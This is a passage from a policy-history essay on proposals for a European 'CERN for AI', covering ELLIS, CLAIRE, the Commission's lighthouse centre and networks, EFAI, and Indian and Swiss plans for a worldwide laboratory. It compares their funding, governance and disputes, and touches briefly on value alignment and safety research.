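By the end of 2025, ELLIS had 1,942 members, 42 full units and two institutes in 17 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. If all 42 units spent only the original minimum, they would invest €63 million a year, about as much as two fully grown institutes, and contribute less than €13 million a year to shared work. In April 2026, ELLIS extended 25 units that had completed their first five years (ELLIS 2026). By late November, it had more than 2,300 members and 52 sites in 21 countries, according to its *Strengthening Europe's Leadership in AI through Research Excellence*.

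The parts of the plan that depended on scientists' cooperation have done well without a treaty. ELLIS has fellows across Europe, joint research programmes and shared doctoral supervision, and it works with companies. ELLIS reported that applications to its doctoral and postdoctoral programme rose by 43% in 2025 and came from 94 countries. This is good evidence that young researchers want to join. But the plan was meant to keep researchers in Europe, and these figures don't measure how many stayed who would otherwise have left.

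The institutes are a partial success. The first is in Tübingen, in Baden-Württemberg, whose government had reserved substantial funds for an institute by around 2020 and endorsed flexible governance on EMBL's model. The second opened in Finland in November 2025, more than seven years after the letter. Finland's education ministry and Foundation PS, set up by the AI entrepreneur Peter Sarlin, support it, and its researchers can use the LUMI supercomputer. According to Aalto University's *ELLIS Institute Finland welcomes 9 new professors as principal investigators*, its first call for group leaders drew 360 applications and led to nine appointments. Still, two institutes fall far short of the European laboratory the researchers had in mind, and most countries in the network have only units.

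ELLIS did not become an intergovernmental organisation like EMBL, so it did not get long-term commitment from member states or a single employer offering permanent careers across Europe. It now describes itself as a "virtual AI research institute". Its president, Serge Belongie, wrote in the annual report that it would raise money for full-time staff to supplement its volunteers, which suggests that its budget is much smaller than EMBL's. In January 2025 ELLIS signed an agreement with EMBL to cooperate on training and research in the life sciences.

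The European Commission has also favoured networks. It selected the European Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence, another distributed body, with 33 institutions in 17 countries. ELLIS announced in November 2026 that it was a partner in the laboratory.

Two weeks later, seven states and the Commission launched a project much closer to a pooled laboratory. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes the European Future AI Initiative as a non-profit research lab committed to open science, with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Its founders include Finland and Germany, the two countries with ELLIS institutes. The governments plan to set it up as a European digital infrastructure consortium, an EU legal form that does not require a new treaty. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the expected start as the second quarter of 2027.

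The founders of EFAI also want to keep talent in Europe, but they emphasize computing power much more than the ELLIS researchers did in 2018. They argue that their planned research needs more computing and engineering than academic labs can manage and more patience than venture capitalists have. The participating states plan to provide 100 million hours of graphics-chip time a year for five years. Private partners, including the German IT company Schwarz Digits and the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over the same period, or €160 million a year. That is close to the full annual budget of the six hypothetical ELLIS labs, whose running costs the researchers had expected governments to pay.

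## The CLAIRE plan for a central European AI hub

On 18 June 2018, eight weeks after the ELLIS letter, three researchers published *A European Vision for AI*, a competing plan with a large central site. They were Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning at Leiden University in the Netherlands; Morten Irgens, vice-rector of Oslo Metropolitan University; and Philipp Slusallek, a scientific director at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). They proposed a Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe, or CLAIRE, and called it a distributed "CERN for AI". By September, more than 160 prominent researchers had signed the plan.

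### Slusallek's case for a shared platform

Slusallek had been making the comparison with CERN since the previous year. Rüland (2025), in *We Need a CERN for AI*, traced the idea's history through interviews with him and others involved. Slusallek had trained as a physicist and learned about CERN through FuturICT, a proposal for a very large EU research project whose managers asked CERN how to run a long collaboration. He concluded that physicists won funding because they coordinated their work and agreed on a few objectives. In October 2017 he called for a CERN for AI at an OECD conference, without having heard of Marcus's proposal.

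Slusallek made a more technical argument in *Artificial Intelligence & Digital Reality*, his slides for a February 2018 talk. He started from self-driving cars, whose software has to cope with events such as a child running into the road. Such events are too rare to provide much training data, and testing on real streets is expensive and difficult, so he wanted to train and test the software in a simulation.

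The simulation would need models of streets, materials, weather, traffic and pedestrian movement. Researchers would learn these models from real data, combine them into scenarios, and generate many variations of each scenario. They would then compare the software's behaviour in the simulation with its behaviour on the road, and improve the models where the two differed. Slusallek hoped this would lead to a virtual version of the TÜV, the German organisations that inspect cars.

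One research group could build a good model of pedestrians but not the whole simulation. Slusallek described existing results as promising but mostly "islands", and asked what AI researchers could learn from CERN and the Human Genome Project. The argument is convincing for common standards and shared software but much weaker for a central building, because groups in different cities can exchange models over the internet, as the genome centres exchanged data.

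At the time, Slusallek was applying the label to "Humane AI", a proposed EU flagship project, rather than to a building. Flagship projects are very large research grants shared by many institutions, and this one would have cost €100 million a year for ten years. The CLAIRE plan proposed a central site four months later.

### A network, centres of excellence and a hub

CLAIRE was to have three parts. The first was a network of existing and new laboratories across Europe, which would choose fundamental research questions together and organise joint work on them. The second was a group of these laboratories that would become centres of excellence, with better equipment and a leading role in their region. The third was the CLAIRE Hub, a new facility where people from the whole network could work together in person.

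Hoos and colleagues wanted the hub to have a large data and computer centre, which CLAIRE described as "Google-scale" in a short summary of the plan. The hub would also have advanced robotics laboratories, test facilities for applications such as autonomous transport, agriculture and automated scientific experiments, laboratories for studying how people use AI systems, and a collection of datasets open to researchers across Europe. Programmers, interface experts and hardware technicians would support the visitors.

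Researchers would visit the hub for a project, a workshop or a sabbatical, and it would not employ permanent scientists. Hoos and colleagues compared this to Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts short meetings of computer scientists, but wanted longer stays and much more equipment.

In February 2020, Hoos said the hub would host up to 800 researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020). Leading academics would receive large research grants in return for spending part of their time there. For comparison, DFKI had just over 500 employees across five German sites in 2017, or more than 900 including research assistants.

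Temporary stays were meant to solve the political problem that a government paying for a hub in another country might lose its best professors to it, along with the students they would have trained and the companies they would have advised. In the interview *Toward a vibrant and exciting AI scene* (Riksen, 2018), Hoos said the founders did not want "a new elite institute" that would take leading researchers from their own countries. If visitors kept their jobs at home, every country could hope to get them back with new skills and contacts.

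This would have eased fears about talent, but the host country would still have received the building, the support jobs and probably more than its share of the start-ups. It also created a practical problem, because large AI projects need the same people for months or years, and a professor on sabbatical may leave halfway through. In CLAIRE's summary, the network's laboratories would do most of the work on large projects, while the hub would coordinate them and scale up the results. The permanent programmers could have provided some continuity, much as CERN's engineers do. But technology companies also wanted to hire good programmers, so the hub would have had to compete with them on pay.

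### What CLAIRE would have cost

Hoos and colleagues deliberately left the organisation and financing open in their first document. CLAIRE's summary later put the total funding at about ten times that of an EU flagship project, "in the same ballpark as CERN", for at least ten years. Slusallek expected €100 million a year for his flagship, so ten times that would be €1 billion a year, or €10 billion over a decade. The money was to come from the EU, national governments and industry.

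ELLIS was far cheaper. The Dutch news site IO+ reported in 2018 that it would need €600 million at the start and €90 million a year afterwards, or €1.5 billion over ten years, roughly the cost of six full-size labs. The totals are not quite comparable, because CLAIRE's also covered the network's laboratories, fellowships, research projects, training and public events. CLAIRE would cost about as much as CERN, but the summary did not give a separate figure for the hub, the part that resembled CERN.

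CLAIRE also wanted to change how grants were awarded, with a substantial part of the money going to scientists on the basis of their track record. Hoos and colleagues pointed to a German scheme that gives excellent researchers up to €1.25 million for a five-page proposal. They wanted separate funding for talented young researchers, who would otherwise lose out.

### What CLAIRE took from CERN

Hoos and colleagues borrowed three things from CERN: a research agenda that many laboratories set together, a central facility, and a name that people everywhere would recognise.

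The joint agenda was the most ambitious of these, because AI researchers with their own computers don't need to agree on what to work on, as physicists sharing an accelerator do. Hoos and colleagues wanted trusted senior scientists and rising younger ones to identify the main questions and the most promising approaches, and to update the list regularly. Individual researchers would keep their academic freedom, so in practice the agenda's influence would have depended on how much grant money came with it.

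They also wanted CLAIRE to become a "trademark" for European AI research. Hoos told Riksen that matching CERN's brand recognition would be "a smashing success for Europe", and he envied the conversations physicists have in CERN's hallways. But a new laboratory could not gain CERN's reputation just by comparing itself to CERN, which earned it through decades of machines and discoveries.

The plan differed from CERN in two ways. AI research depended less on a single experimental facility, so more of the work would happen outside the hub. CLAIRE would also work much more closely with industry to turn results into products quickly.

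According to Rüland, some of the founders were unhappy with the label "CERN for AI" because people associated CERN with another field and another way of working. The founding document mostly calls the central site the CLAIRE Hub. Even sympathetic writers could misunderstand the plan. Schommer (2019), in *Ein europäisches CERN für die Künstliche Intelligenz*, told readers of a Luxembourg newspaper that CLAIRE followed the CERN model, but used "CLAIRE hubs" to mean the regional centres of excellence and did not mention a central facility. CLAIRE nevertheless kept the label, and its page *CERN for AI* calls the idea one of its signature elements since 2018.

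### Safety and competitiveness

Hoos and colleagues addressed the risks of AI more directly than the ELLIS researchers had. They listed value alignment among CLAIRE's research topics, together with fairness, transparency and explainability. Value alignment, a central problem in AI safety, means making AI systems pursue goals that fit human values. The founders wanted AI "aligned to European values", which gave the term a regional meaning. They did not separate the question of whose values a system should follow from the problem of getting it to follow any values reliably.

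They also proposed an "AI manifesto" modelled on the Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955, in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned that nuclear war could end humanity. The AI manifesto would set limits for the responsible use of AI and define how to assess whether a system stayed within them. It would also describe the expected consequences of deploying specialised systems and of creating "general, human-level AI".

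The comparison is loose, because the 1955 signatories mainly urged governments to give up war and did not write rules for using a technology. Hoos and colleagues thought human-level AI deserved preparation and wanted testable limits, both uncommon ideas in European research policy in 2018. But they did not connect the manifesto to the hub, and scientists could have written it without a new laboratory.

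Some supporters saw a closer link between safety and CLAIRE's research. Giuseppe De Giacomo of Sapienza University in Rome warned in a statement published by CLAIRE that systems would soon reprogram themselves. He wanted human oversight and specifications to constrain them, so that people could understand and analyse what they did. CLAIRE's *FAQ* presents the combination of machine learning with automated reasoning, which derives conclusions using logical rules, as a basis for safe AI. Engineers already used automated reasoning to find errors in computer chips and software. This was a plausible safety agenda, but it did not describe how the hub would pursue it.

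Competitiveness took up far more of CLAIRE's case. Hoos and colleagues began with American, Canadian and Chinese investments and warned that Europe was losing talent. They wanted governments to create CLAIRE as quickly as possible, mainly to keep researchers in Europe and start setting a joint agenda. *We Need to Take Bold Steps to Keep Europe Competitive* (2018), CLAIRE's press release about a meeting of 100 people in Brussels, declared that "science is power" and put American investment in commercial AI in the previous year at €12 billion to €19 billion.

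Hoos told Riksen that he did not see CLAIRE as a race with the United States or China. He wanted Europe to concentrate on what it did well and give its AI a distinct character. The founders could also argue that competitiveness served their ethical aims, because Europeans would have little control over systems that foreign companies designed. This is a reasonable argument for building AI in Europe, but a system under European control could still fail in dangerous ways, and pressure to catch up quickly would leave less time to prevent such failures.

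### The disagreement with ELLIS

The two groups were friendly at first. CLAIRE's founders said the ELLIS letter had inspired them, and in October 2018 Riksen reported that the groups endorsed each other's proposals. But they were asking the same governments for money, and their plans differed in important ways.

| | CLAIRE | ELLIS |
|---|---|---|
| Field | All of AI | Machine learning and closely related areas |
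| Sites | A central hub, with centres of excellence around it | A lab in each partner country |
| Researchers | Visitors at the hub, employed elsewhere | Permanent jobs in the labs |
| Breadth | All of Europe, including groups just below the top level | Strict selection for excellence |
| Cost over ten years | About €10 billion | About €1.5 billion |

CLAIRE's supporters objected to equating AI with machine learning. They wanted to include reasoning, planning, search, robotics and systems of several interacting programs. CLAIRE's *Memo on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Europe*, a response to two articles in *The Economist* in September 2018, argued that Europe was strong in these areas and that the next generation of AI would combine several of them. ELLIS's researchers considered machine learning the heart of the AI revolution and wanted to concentrate on it.

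ELLIS better predicted where progress would come from. Machine learning soon dominated work on images as well as language, two fields that CLAIRE had listed separately. Rüland reports that ELLIS shifted towards language models and other very large models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. An interviewee from LAION, a non-profit that promotes open machine learning research, thought CLAIRE had not fully embraced these models. CLAIRE was right that other methods remained useful, especially for checking results. But covering "all of AI" made the hub's purpose hard to explain and obliged the founders to promise something to almost every group in the field.

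CLAIRE's best argument for a single site was scale. Frank van Harmelen, an Amsterdam computer scientist who supported the plan, told Riksen it made no sense to build the same massive infrastructure in several countries. Hoos said Europe needed a "critical mass" of people, and the memo warned that funding a loose network of existing groups would not be enough.

ELLIS's supporters replied that neither the computers nor the people had to be in one place. According to Rüland, they feared that a central facility would cut research off from local companies, researchers and citizens, take up much of the EU's funding, and still fail to attract promising young people. Daniela Diaconu, ELLIS's scientific coordinator, told Times Higher Education that no single organisation could meet all the needs now grouped under AI.

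Van Harmelen was right about duplication, and the rising cost of training has strengthened his argument. A computer ten times as large can train models that ten separate small ones cannot easily train together. But researchers can use such a computer remotely, so the argument supports pooling money for hardware much more than moving 800 people to it. The robotics laboratories, test sites and hallway conversations did require people to be present, although it is hard to know how much the conversations were worth.

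Slusallek also raised the idea in an expert group on AI that the European Commission set up in 2018. The group could not agree on the idea and left it out of its reports. Two members told Rüland that some colleagues saw no need for a central facility or expected that politicians would not agree on a site.

CLAIRE and ELLIS differed less on selection than their slogans suggest. Both planned to choose centres of excellence and reward researchers with strong records. But CLAIRE also wanted to help groups just below the top level improve, and to draw on talent from every part of the continent. ELLIS was stricter because it thought the best people would go where other outstanding people worked.

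Strict selection suits a laboratory that competes with Google for a few dozen scientists, but broad inclusion makes more sense for a project that needs money from many governments, because each can expect something for its own researchers. CLAIRE needed broad support to pay for a hub the size of CERN, but including more countries and fields reduced the share of the money the hub could take without disappointing them.

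ELLIS's permanent jobs also addressed the brain drain more directly than CLAIRE's plan, which offered researchers grants, equipment and time at the hub but left them on their existing contracts. In 2019, Leiden University's *Major steps towards realising a bold vision for European Excellence in AI* listed reasons why talent was leaving, including low salaries, a lack of exciting projects, poor infrastructure and bureaucracy. A hub could have improved the projects and infrastructure but would have done little about salaries.

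### Kersting's scientific case for a hub

In May 2021, Kristian Kersting, a professor of machine learning at the Technical University of Darmstadt and an early supporter of CLAIRE, gave the idea a clearer scientific goal. *To the moon and back again* (Kersting, 2021), a column in the German newspaper *Die Welt*, called for a European organisation that would look for the fundamental laws of intelligent behaviour, as CERN looks for the laws of the universe, and publish its findings. Its main task would be to "fuse" deep learning with reasoning and make AI more energy-efficient in the process.

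Kersting cited an estimate that OpenAI used 190,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity to train GPT-3, enough to drive a car to the moon and back. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it would take more than a thousand years to use as much energy, even though it has an estimated 100 trillion connections and GPT-3 had only 175 billion. Kersting took this as a sign that much better methods must be possible.

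The contrast is striking, but it does not show how to build an efficient machine or whether reasoning is what is missing. It is also unclear whether intelligence has fundamental laws in the sense that physics does. Even so, Kersting's version improves on "all of AI" because he names a problem and explains why solving it would matter.

The column is weaker on why this work needs a central laboratory. Small groups can study how to combine learning with reasoning, and many already did. Kersting noted that very few groups had the infrastructure to train a model like GPT-3, but he mentioned this as good news for the climate. It is probably the best reason for a shared facility. Companies later made their models much better at reasoning, mainly by training neural networks to work through problems step by step. They had the large computers and permanent teams this required. CLAIRE's plan provided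 for the computers but only partly for the teams.

### From CLAIRE to CAIRNE

By March 2019 the CLAIRE association had more than 250 research groups and institutes, and it announced offices in The Hague, Oslo, Prague, Rome and Saarbrücken. At a meeting in Rome that month, 100 experts discussed the criteria and process for choosing the hub's site. Members later organised events, lobbied politicians and took part in EU projects. By its fifth anniversary in 2023, the association had more than 470 laboratories, according to ZHAW, the Swiss university that hosts one of its offices.

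These members already had their own employers and buildings. The association could bring them together and speak for them, but it could not afford to build a data centre or pay hundreds of visitors. The European Commission used similar language about a "lighthouse" centre in 2020 but then funded networks.

After five years, the association changed its acronym from CLAIRE to CAIRNE, pronounced "kern", following a legal challenge. Somebody else had registered CLAIRE as a trademark. The association's full name stayed the same.

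CLAIRE's leaders continued to ask for a hub. In 2023, CLAIRE and euRobotics, a European robotics association, proposed a "Moonshot in AI" that included a CERN for AI and would cost €100 billion, about ten times the cost of the original plan's first decade. Rüland found that the two groups used the CERN label less prominently in 2024, and one interviewee said that criticism had "tainted" the label.

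In early 2026, Hoos and Irgens accused the Commission of applying the CERN label to programmes that bore little resemblance to CERN, in *The European Commission is playing with words*. Their own use of the label had also become stricter. In 2018 they had left the legal form open, expected industry to contribute, and stressed how much of the work would happen outside the hub. They now wanted an intergovernmental treaty, stable funding from public sources alone, and a physically concentrated laboratory. They still wanted scientists to visit the hub and then return home, but no hub existed yet.

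## The European Commission's lighthouse centre and the networks funded in its place

On 19 February 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, called for a "lighthouse centre" of AI research. Holger Hoos saw this as an endorsement of CLAIRE's plan for a hub. But the Commission had been planning since 2018 to fund networks of existing institutes, and the first competition for that funding had already closed when it proposed the centre. By April 2021 it was describing the lighthouse as a network too.

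### The first strategy, in 2018

On 10 April 2018, 24 EU member states and Norway signed a declaration promising to cooperate on AI, including on support for research centres. The other member states signed later. In *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2019), Charlotte Stix, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, took the declaration as a serious sign that governments intended to work together, although it was not binding. Her survey covers most of what the EU was funding or considering at the time.

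The European Commission published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), 15 days after the declaration. The strategy warned that without more investment the EU risked a brain drain and might end up only consuming AI developed by others. The Commission raised its own spending on AI research to about €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020, 70% more than before. It hoped that governments and companies would bring the total to more than €20 billion over the same period.

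The Commission promised to strengthen existing research "excellence centres" and help them work together. The ELLIS researchers had published their letter only the day before, too late to influence this promise. The Commission was also less worried than they were about European research. It pointed to a citation ranking in which Europe had 32 of the top 100 AI institutions, the United States 30 and China 15. It was more concerned that European companies were slow to use AI. In 2017 only 10% of small and medium-sized businesses in the EU analysed big data.

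The budget that followed in December reflected the same priority. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) planned €50 million in 2020 for "tighter networks" of research centres, about a thirtieth of the €1.5 billion. The Commission planned to spend around €390 million on platforms and large pilot projects in 2019 and 2020, and after that it wanted another €1.5 billion for sites where companies could test AI products.

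The Commission was willing to concentrate money in some areas. It wanted a few large testing sites, open to users from all over Europe, because it thought that many small ones would duplicate each other's work. The European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, set up in November 2018, also pooled money from the EU, most of its member states and industry to buy supercomputers. Stix put its total funding at around €1 billion. European governments could therefore agree to buy large machines together, as CERN's members do. A supercomputer was politically easier than a research institute because scientists could use it without leaving their jobs at home.

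Stix also described three proposals for a pan-European AI laboratory, by Marcus, ELLIS and CLAIRE, which she thought pointed to a significant gap in what the EU offered. She reported that supporters of ELLIS and CLAIRE had agreed to campaign together for shared computing at "Google scale". She called the status of Marcus's proposal "unclear" and described it as a European organisation backed by most EU member states, although he had called for an international one. Renda (2019) also included a "CERN for AI" among the policies Europe could consider to become more competitive, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Brussels think tank the Centre for European Policy Studies.

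### The end of the flagship scheme

The EU had two main ways to fund a research project with partners in many countries. The larger was the flagship project, worth about €1 billion over ten years. According to the European Commission's *Preparatory Actions for new FET Flagships*, applicants had to name a unifying goal and a grand scientific challenge, and explain why it would be a "game-changer". The other was an ordinary competitive grant. The Commission published a call on a topic, groups of institutions applied together, and the winners received a few million euros for a few years.

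Humane AI, the project that Slusallek had been calling a CERN for AI in early 2018, was a bid for an FET Flagship. The European Commission's *Preparatory Actions for FET Flagships* (2019) lists it among the candidates that began a year of preparation on 1 March 2019, alongside projects on batteries and solar energy. The Commission's *Europe's humane vision for artificial intelligence* reports that it had 35 partners from 17 countries. They wanted to build AI that would extend human intelligence instead of replacing it, through systems that could learn complex models of the world, explain themselves and adapt to new surroundings. Research.fi's *Toward AI Systems That Augment and Empower Humans* records a grant of €999,250 for the preparation.

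The Commission then decided not to launch any new flagships under Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, according to Chemistry World's *European commission to scrap €1 billion research flagships*. The decision came midway through a competition to choose two or three winners from a shortlist of six. The three existing flagships, on graphene, the human brain and quantum technologies, would continue.

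J-F. Buggenhout, who ran the Commission's flagships unit, quoted a revised passage of the Horizon Europe legislation in *Graphene & Human Brain Project Flagships and the six preparatory actions* (2020). Under that passage, the candidates' plans would inform the EU's new research missions, partnerships and ordinary calls. As a result, Humane AI's partners had to look for much smaller grants.

### What the Human Brain Project had taught

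By then one flagship, the Human Brain Project, had badly divided its field. It started in 2013 under the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who wanted to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer. In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter threatening to boycott the project. They considered its approach too narrow and its management opaque, and they were angry that its leaders had just dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces thought and behaviour, from the core programme. Mediators accepted many of these complaints in 2015. The project changed its management and moved towards building databases and computing tools for brain researchers. It ended in 2023 without simulating a whole brain.

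This complicates Kowarski's case for an ambitious and sharply defined goal. Markram had such a goal, but many neuroscientists did not think a simulated brain was the right thing to build, whereas physicists had agreed that they needed an accelerator. The argument between CLAIRE and ELLIS showed that AI researchers were at least as divided as the neuroscientists, and a billion-euro AI project could easily have led to a similar fight over what to include.

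The Human Brain Project also had no central laboratory comparable to CERN's, although Stix presented both as models for large-scale European AI research. By her figures, the brain project had about 444 full-time staff at 116 universities and research centres, an average of fewer than four at each. Its budget from April 2016 to March 2018 was €89 million, or about €45 million a year. A flagship could therefore spend a lot of money without bringing many people together, and Humane AI, with its 35 partners, would probably have had the same problem.

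The brain project's troubles probably hurt the flagship scheme, but the evidence that they ended it is circumstantial, and the Commission kept funding the project itself.

### The 2019 call for networks

The ordinary grants went ahead. The European Commission would choose up to four networks and expected each to ask for up to €12 million, according to its *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*. A separate project would get up to €2 million to coordinate them. Leading researchers from major institutes had to run each network and bring in the best scientists from across Europe. The members would agree on a research agenda, carry out joint projects, exchange staff and set up doctoral programmes with companies. They could pass on up to a fifth of the grant to outside groups.

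The Commission used much of the vocabulary of the laboratory proposals, calling for "critical mass" and a "virtual laboratory" that would attract talent and serve as a shared facility. But the grants were meant to help existing laboratories cooperate, not to create a new one, and applicants had to show that they already had access to the necessary computers, data, robots and engineers.

The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence 2021 Review* (2021) names the winners as AI4Media, ELISE, HumanE-AI-Net and TAILOR, with a fifth project, VISION, coordinating them. Total funding was €50 million. Three of the networks were to run for three years and one for four.

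The Commission funded several rival groups at once. ELISE was the ELLIS researchers' network, and HumanE-AI-Net continued the work of Humane AI. TAILOR combined machine learning with reasoning and optimisation, an approach that CLAIRE had been defending against ELLIS. AI4Media worked on AI for the media. Funding all of them was a good way to avoid another quarrel like the one over the Human Brain Project, but it also meant the Commission did not have to decide which kind of AI research Europe should concentrate on.

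These grants were tiny compared with what the laboratory proposals had asked for.

| What the money was for | Amount | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| A flagship, as planned | About €1 billion over ten years | €100 million |
| The Human Brain Project, 2016 to 2018 | €89 million over two years | About €45 million |
| One full-size ELLIS lab, running costs only | Set by the year | €30 million |
| One network of excellence | About €12 million over three years | €4 million |

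A network's whole grant would have covered the running costs of one full-size ELLIS lab for less than five months, or paid for about an eighth of the lab's €100 million infrastructure. The network also had to share the grant among its partners. An equal split among 35 partners, the number in the Humane AI group, would give each about €114,000 a year, enough for perhaps one or two researchers.

The comparison is a little unfair to the networks because national governments and universities were already paying for the members' buildings and most of their salaries. A small grant can get people to work together who otherwise wouldn't, within a year or two and without a treaty. But the networks could do little about the brain drain. Stix had noticed that EU schemes focused more on training people than on keeping them. The new doctoral programmes were supposed to keep graduates in Europe, but a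 temporary grant could not fund permanent jobs for them.

### CERN's own draft bid

CERN was one of the possible applicants. On 2 September 2019, ten weeks before the deadline, its staff outlined a bid in slides called *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres* (2019), which took their title from the call.

CERN staff wanted the grant mainly for physics. Several departments were already doing AI research, often on a best-effort basis, and the staff hoped to organise it and fund it properly. They also wanted a lasting network of skills and computing resources to support the experiments, and a bid that gave scientific research as much weight as industrial and social uses of AI.

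The network would have had a central hub and regional "mini-hubs", which would offer computing power, research and contact with local users. The staff listed discussions with supercomputing centres in Germany, Italy, Spain and Switzerland, and with technology companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. They also had contacts in medicine, agriculture, finance and the car industry, but thought someone else should lead that part. Meanwhile, CERN's knowledge transfer group was working on a different kind of AI centre, where outside companies could come for advice.

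The plan was still rough, and the staff were asking for suggestions about who should join. CERN did not lead any of the four winning networks, and it is unclear whether CERN submitted the bid. In 2021 CERN's EU office advertised the next call for networks in *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, but research organisations routinely list calls they don't enter.

None of this amounted to a CERN for AI. The CERN staff wanted AI that would be useful to physicists, and the €12 million they could have won was about 1% of CERN's annual budget. They knew how a central laboratory worked, but they planned a network because the Commission was funding networks.

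### The lighthouse centre in the White Paper

The competition closed on 13 November 2019. Three months later, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) set out options for public consultation on research and regulation. The regulatory part led to the EU's AI Act. In the research part, the Commission wrote that Europe could not afford to keep its fragmented landscape of centres, "with none reaching the scale necessary to compete with the leading institutes globally". It called for a lighthouse centre that would coordinate the centres' efforts, become a world reference for AI, and attract investment and the best researchers.

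CLAIRE and ELLIS had been making much the same diagnosis for almost two years. But the Commission did not give the lighthouse centre a budget or a site, and it did not say whether the centre would employ its own scientists. In its numbered list of actions, which was more cautious than the surrounding text, the Commission promised to "facilitate the creation of excellence and testing centres", in the plural, with European, national and private money. The only dedicated funding it mentioned was for testing.

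The Commission did add that this might include a new legal instrument, but it did not commit to one. The mention of a legal instrument was the most promising part of the White Paper for anyone hoping for a pooled laboratory, because a permanent institution needs a legal form and an income that outlast a research grant.

To show how far behind Europe was, the Commission compared 2016 investment in AI. It used figures from the consulting firm McKinsey, as it had in its 2018 strategy, but the strategy gave them as ranges.

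| Region | 2018 strategy | 2020 White Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | €2.4 billion to €3.2 billion | €3.2 billion |
| Asia | €6.5 billion to €9.7 billion | €6.5 billion |
| North America | €12.1 billion to €18.6 billion | €12.1 billion |

The White Paper used the top of the range for Europe and the bottom for North America and Asia, which put North American investment at almost four times Europe's. Using the bottom of the range for Europe and the top for North America would have made it almost eight times. The choice is odd because it made the gap look as small as possible when the Commission was trying to persuade governments to spend more.

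The figures are also weak evidence for a laboratory. Times Higher Education described them as spending on research and innovation, but the Commission had labelled them private investment in its 2018 strategy. They mostly show that American companies were spending far more than European ones, which a public research centre could not change by itself. Even on the White Paper's numbers, North America was €8.9 billion ahead, while CLAIRE's whole plan would have cost about €1 billion a year. At most, a laboratory could have given some researchers a reason to turn down offers from American companies.

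### How the centre became a network

The White Paper was vague enough for both camps to read it as supporting their plans. Hoos called it a step towards an AI equivalent of CERN. Nuria Oliver, a computer scientist on the ELLIS board, told Times Higher Education that ELLIS wanted a "network of excellence" with laboratories across the continent. The magazine also noted that member states might fear that a central hub would undercut their national AI strategies. The Commission had contributed to this problem in 2018 by encouraging every member state to adopt such a strategy by mid-2019, and many governments now had plans and institutes of their own to protect.

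In the public consultation, 86% of respondents considered support for existing networks very important, and 64% said the same of a lighthouse centre, according to Research Professional News' *Respondents favoured supporting existing networks over creating a new AI centre*. This was hardly a rejection of the centre, since people could support both. People who answer such consultations also tend to have a stake in the result, which may have favoured the networks because they already had many members, while the centre had no staff yet. Still, the Commission could now say that the cheaper and less controversial option was also the more popular one.

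In its April 2021 review of the coordinated plan, the European Commission no longer called the lighthouse a centre. It promised to set up "an AI lighthouse for Europe, as announced in the White Paper", as an alliance of research organisations with a common roadmap, built on the existing and future networks. The lighthouse was still meant to attract talent and become a world reference. The Commission encouraged member states to set up national and regional centres, which would join the EU-funded networks to form a "distributed European AI lighthouse".

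The Commission had also changed its description, and perhaps its view, of what was wrong with European research. In its 2020 White Paper, it said that no single centre was large enough. In 2021 it expected that, once the leading institutes were working on common challenges, Europe's diversity would "stimulate healthy competition, rather than the fragmentation of the AI community". This argument has some merit, because separate groups try different ideas and a central laboratory can back the wrong one. But coordination does not give any of the institutes the size that the Commission had said they lacked.

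The next two calls completed the change from a centre to networks. In the European Commission's 2021 call, *European Network of AI Excellence Centres*, the lighthouse consists of "key pillars", each a network specialising in one topic. The Commission now dated the lighthouse's beginning to the 2019 call, which it had published before it first proposed a lighthouse centre. The 2022 call, which had the same main title, asked each network to gather the best teams in a "strongly connected virtual institute".

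The 2021 call was for a network on safe and secure AI. Its topics included testing how well systems withstand faults and attacks, protecting privacy, and making systems explainable enough for people to notice and prevent harm. The lighthouse therefore led to some public funding for safety research, though mainly on the reliability of AI products rather than the dangers of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The Commission wanted the network to unite the best teams and bring every other European team up to their level, which combined ELLIS's aim with CLAIRE's in a single research grant.

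The Commission did not directly explain why it dropped the single centre. It said the networks were needed to build critical mass and end fragmentation, the same reasons it had given for the centre. The closest it came to an explanation was a remark in the 2021 review that it had used the consultation, along with advice from AI researchers and industry, to plan additional networks.

The timing probably mattered more than the consultation. Planning for the networks had begun more than a year before the Commission proposed the lighthouse, and by the time of the review the networks were running and could serve as the lighthouse's first part. A central laboratory would have needed a site, a legal form and a large budget that member states had not offered. The EU's biggest new source of money, a pandemic recovery fund of €672.5 billion in loans and grants, also favoured national projects. Member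 states were to spend it under their own plans, and the Commission suggested that they use some of it for national AI centres. A government could now build an institute at home largely at the EU's expense, so it had little reason to pay for one in another country.

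## Proposals for a worldwide laboratory from India and Switzerland

While European researchers argued about hubs and networks for Europe, two other proposals were worldwide in scope, like Marcus's. In June 2018, the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog wrote that India should take the lead in creating a "People's AI, the CERN for AI". In *A Politically Neutral Hub for Basic AI Research* (March 2019), Sophie-Charlotte Fischer and Andreas Wenger, security researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, proposed a politically neutral laboratory.

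### India's "People's AI"

In his 2018 budget speech, India's finance minister asked NITI Aayog to set up a national AI programme. The resulting strategy is mostly about using AI in healthcare, farming, education, cities and transport. India had started late, so NITI Aayog wanted to adapt existing technology to Indian problems and then offer the results to other developing countries. The "CERN for AI" proposal takes up only about two pages, which open with a quotation from Marcus's op-ed.

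NITI Aayog thought that AI research was too focused on narrow applications and that researchers were struggling with questions about ethics, security and privacy. It suggested that a global public institution work on general AI, ways to explain AI systems' decisions, the anonymisation of personal data, and ethics. The institution would also apply AI to large problems in health, education, agriculture and urban growth.

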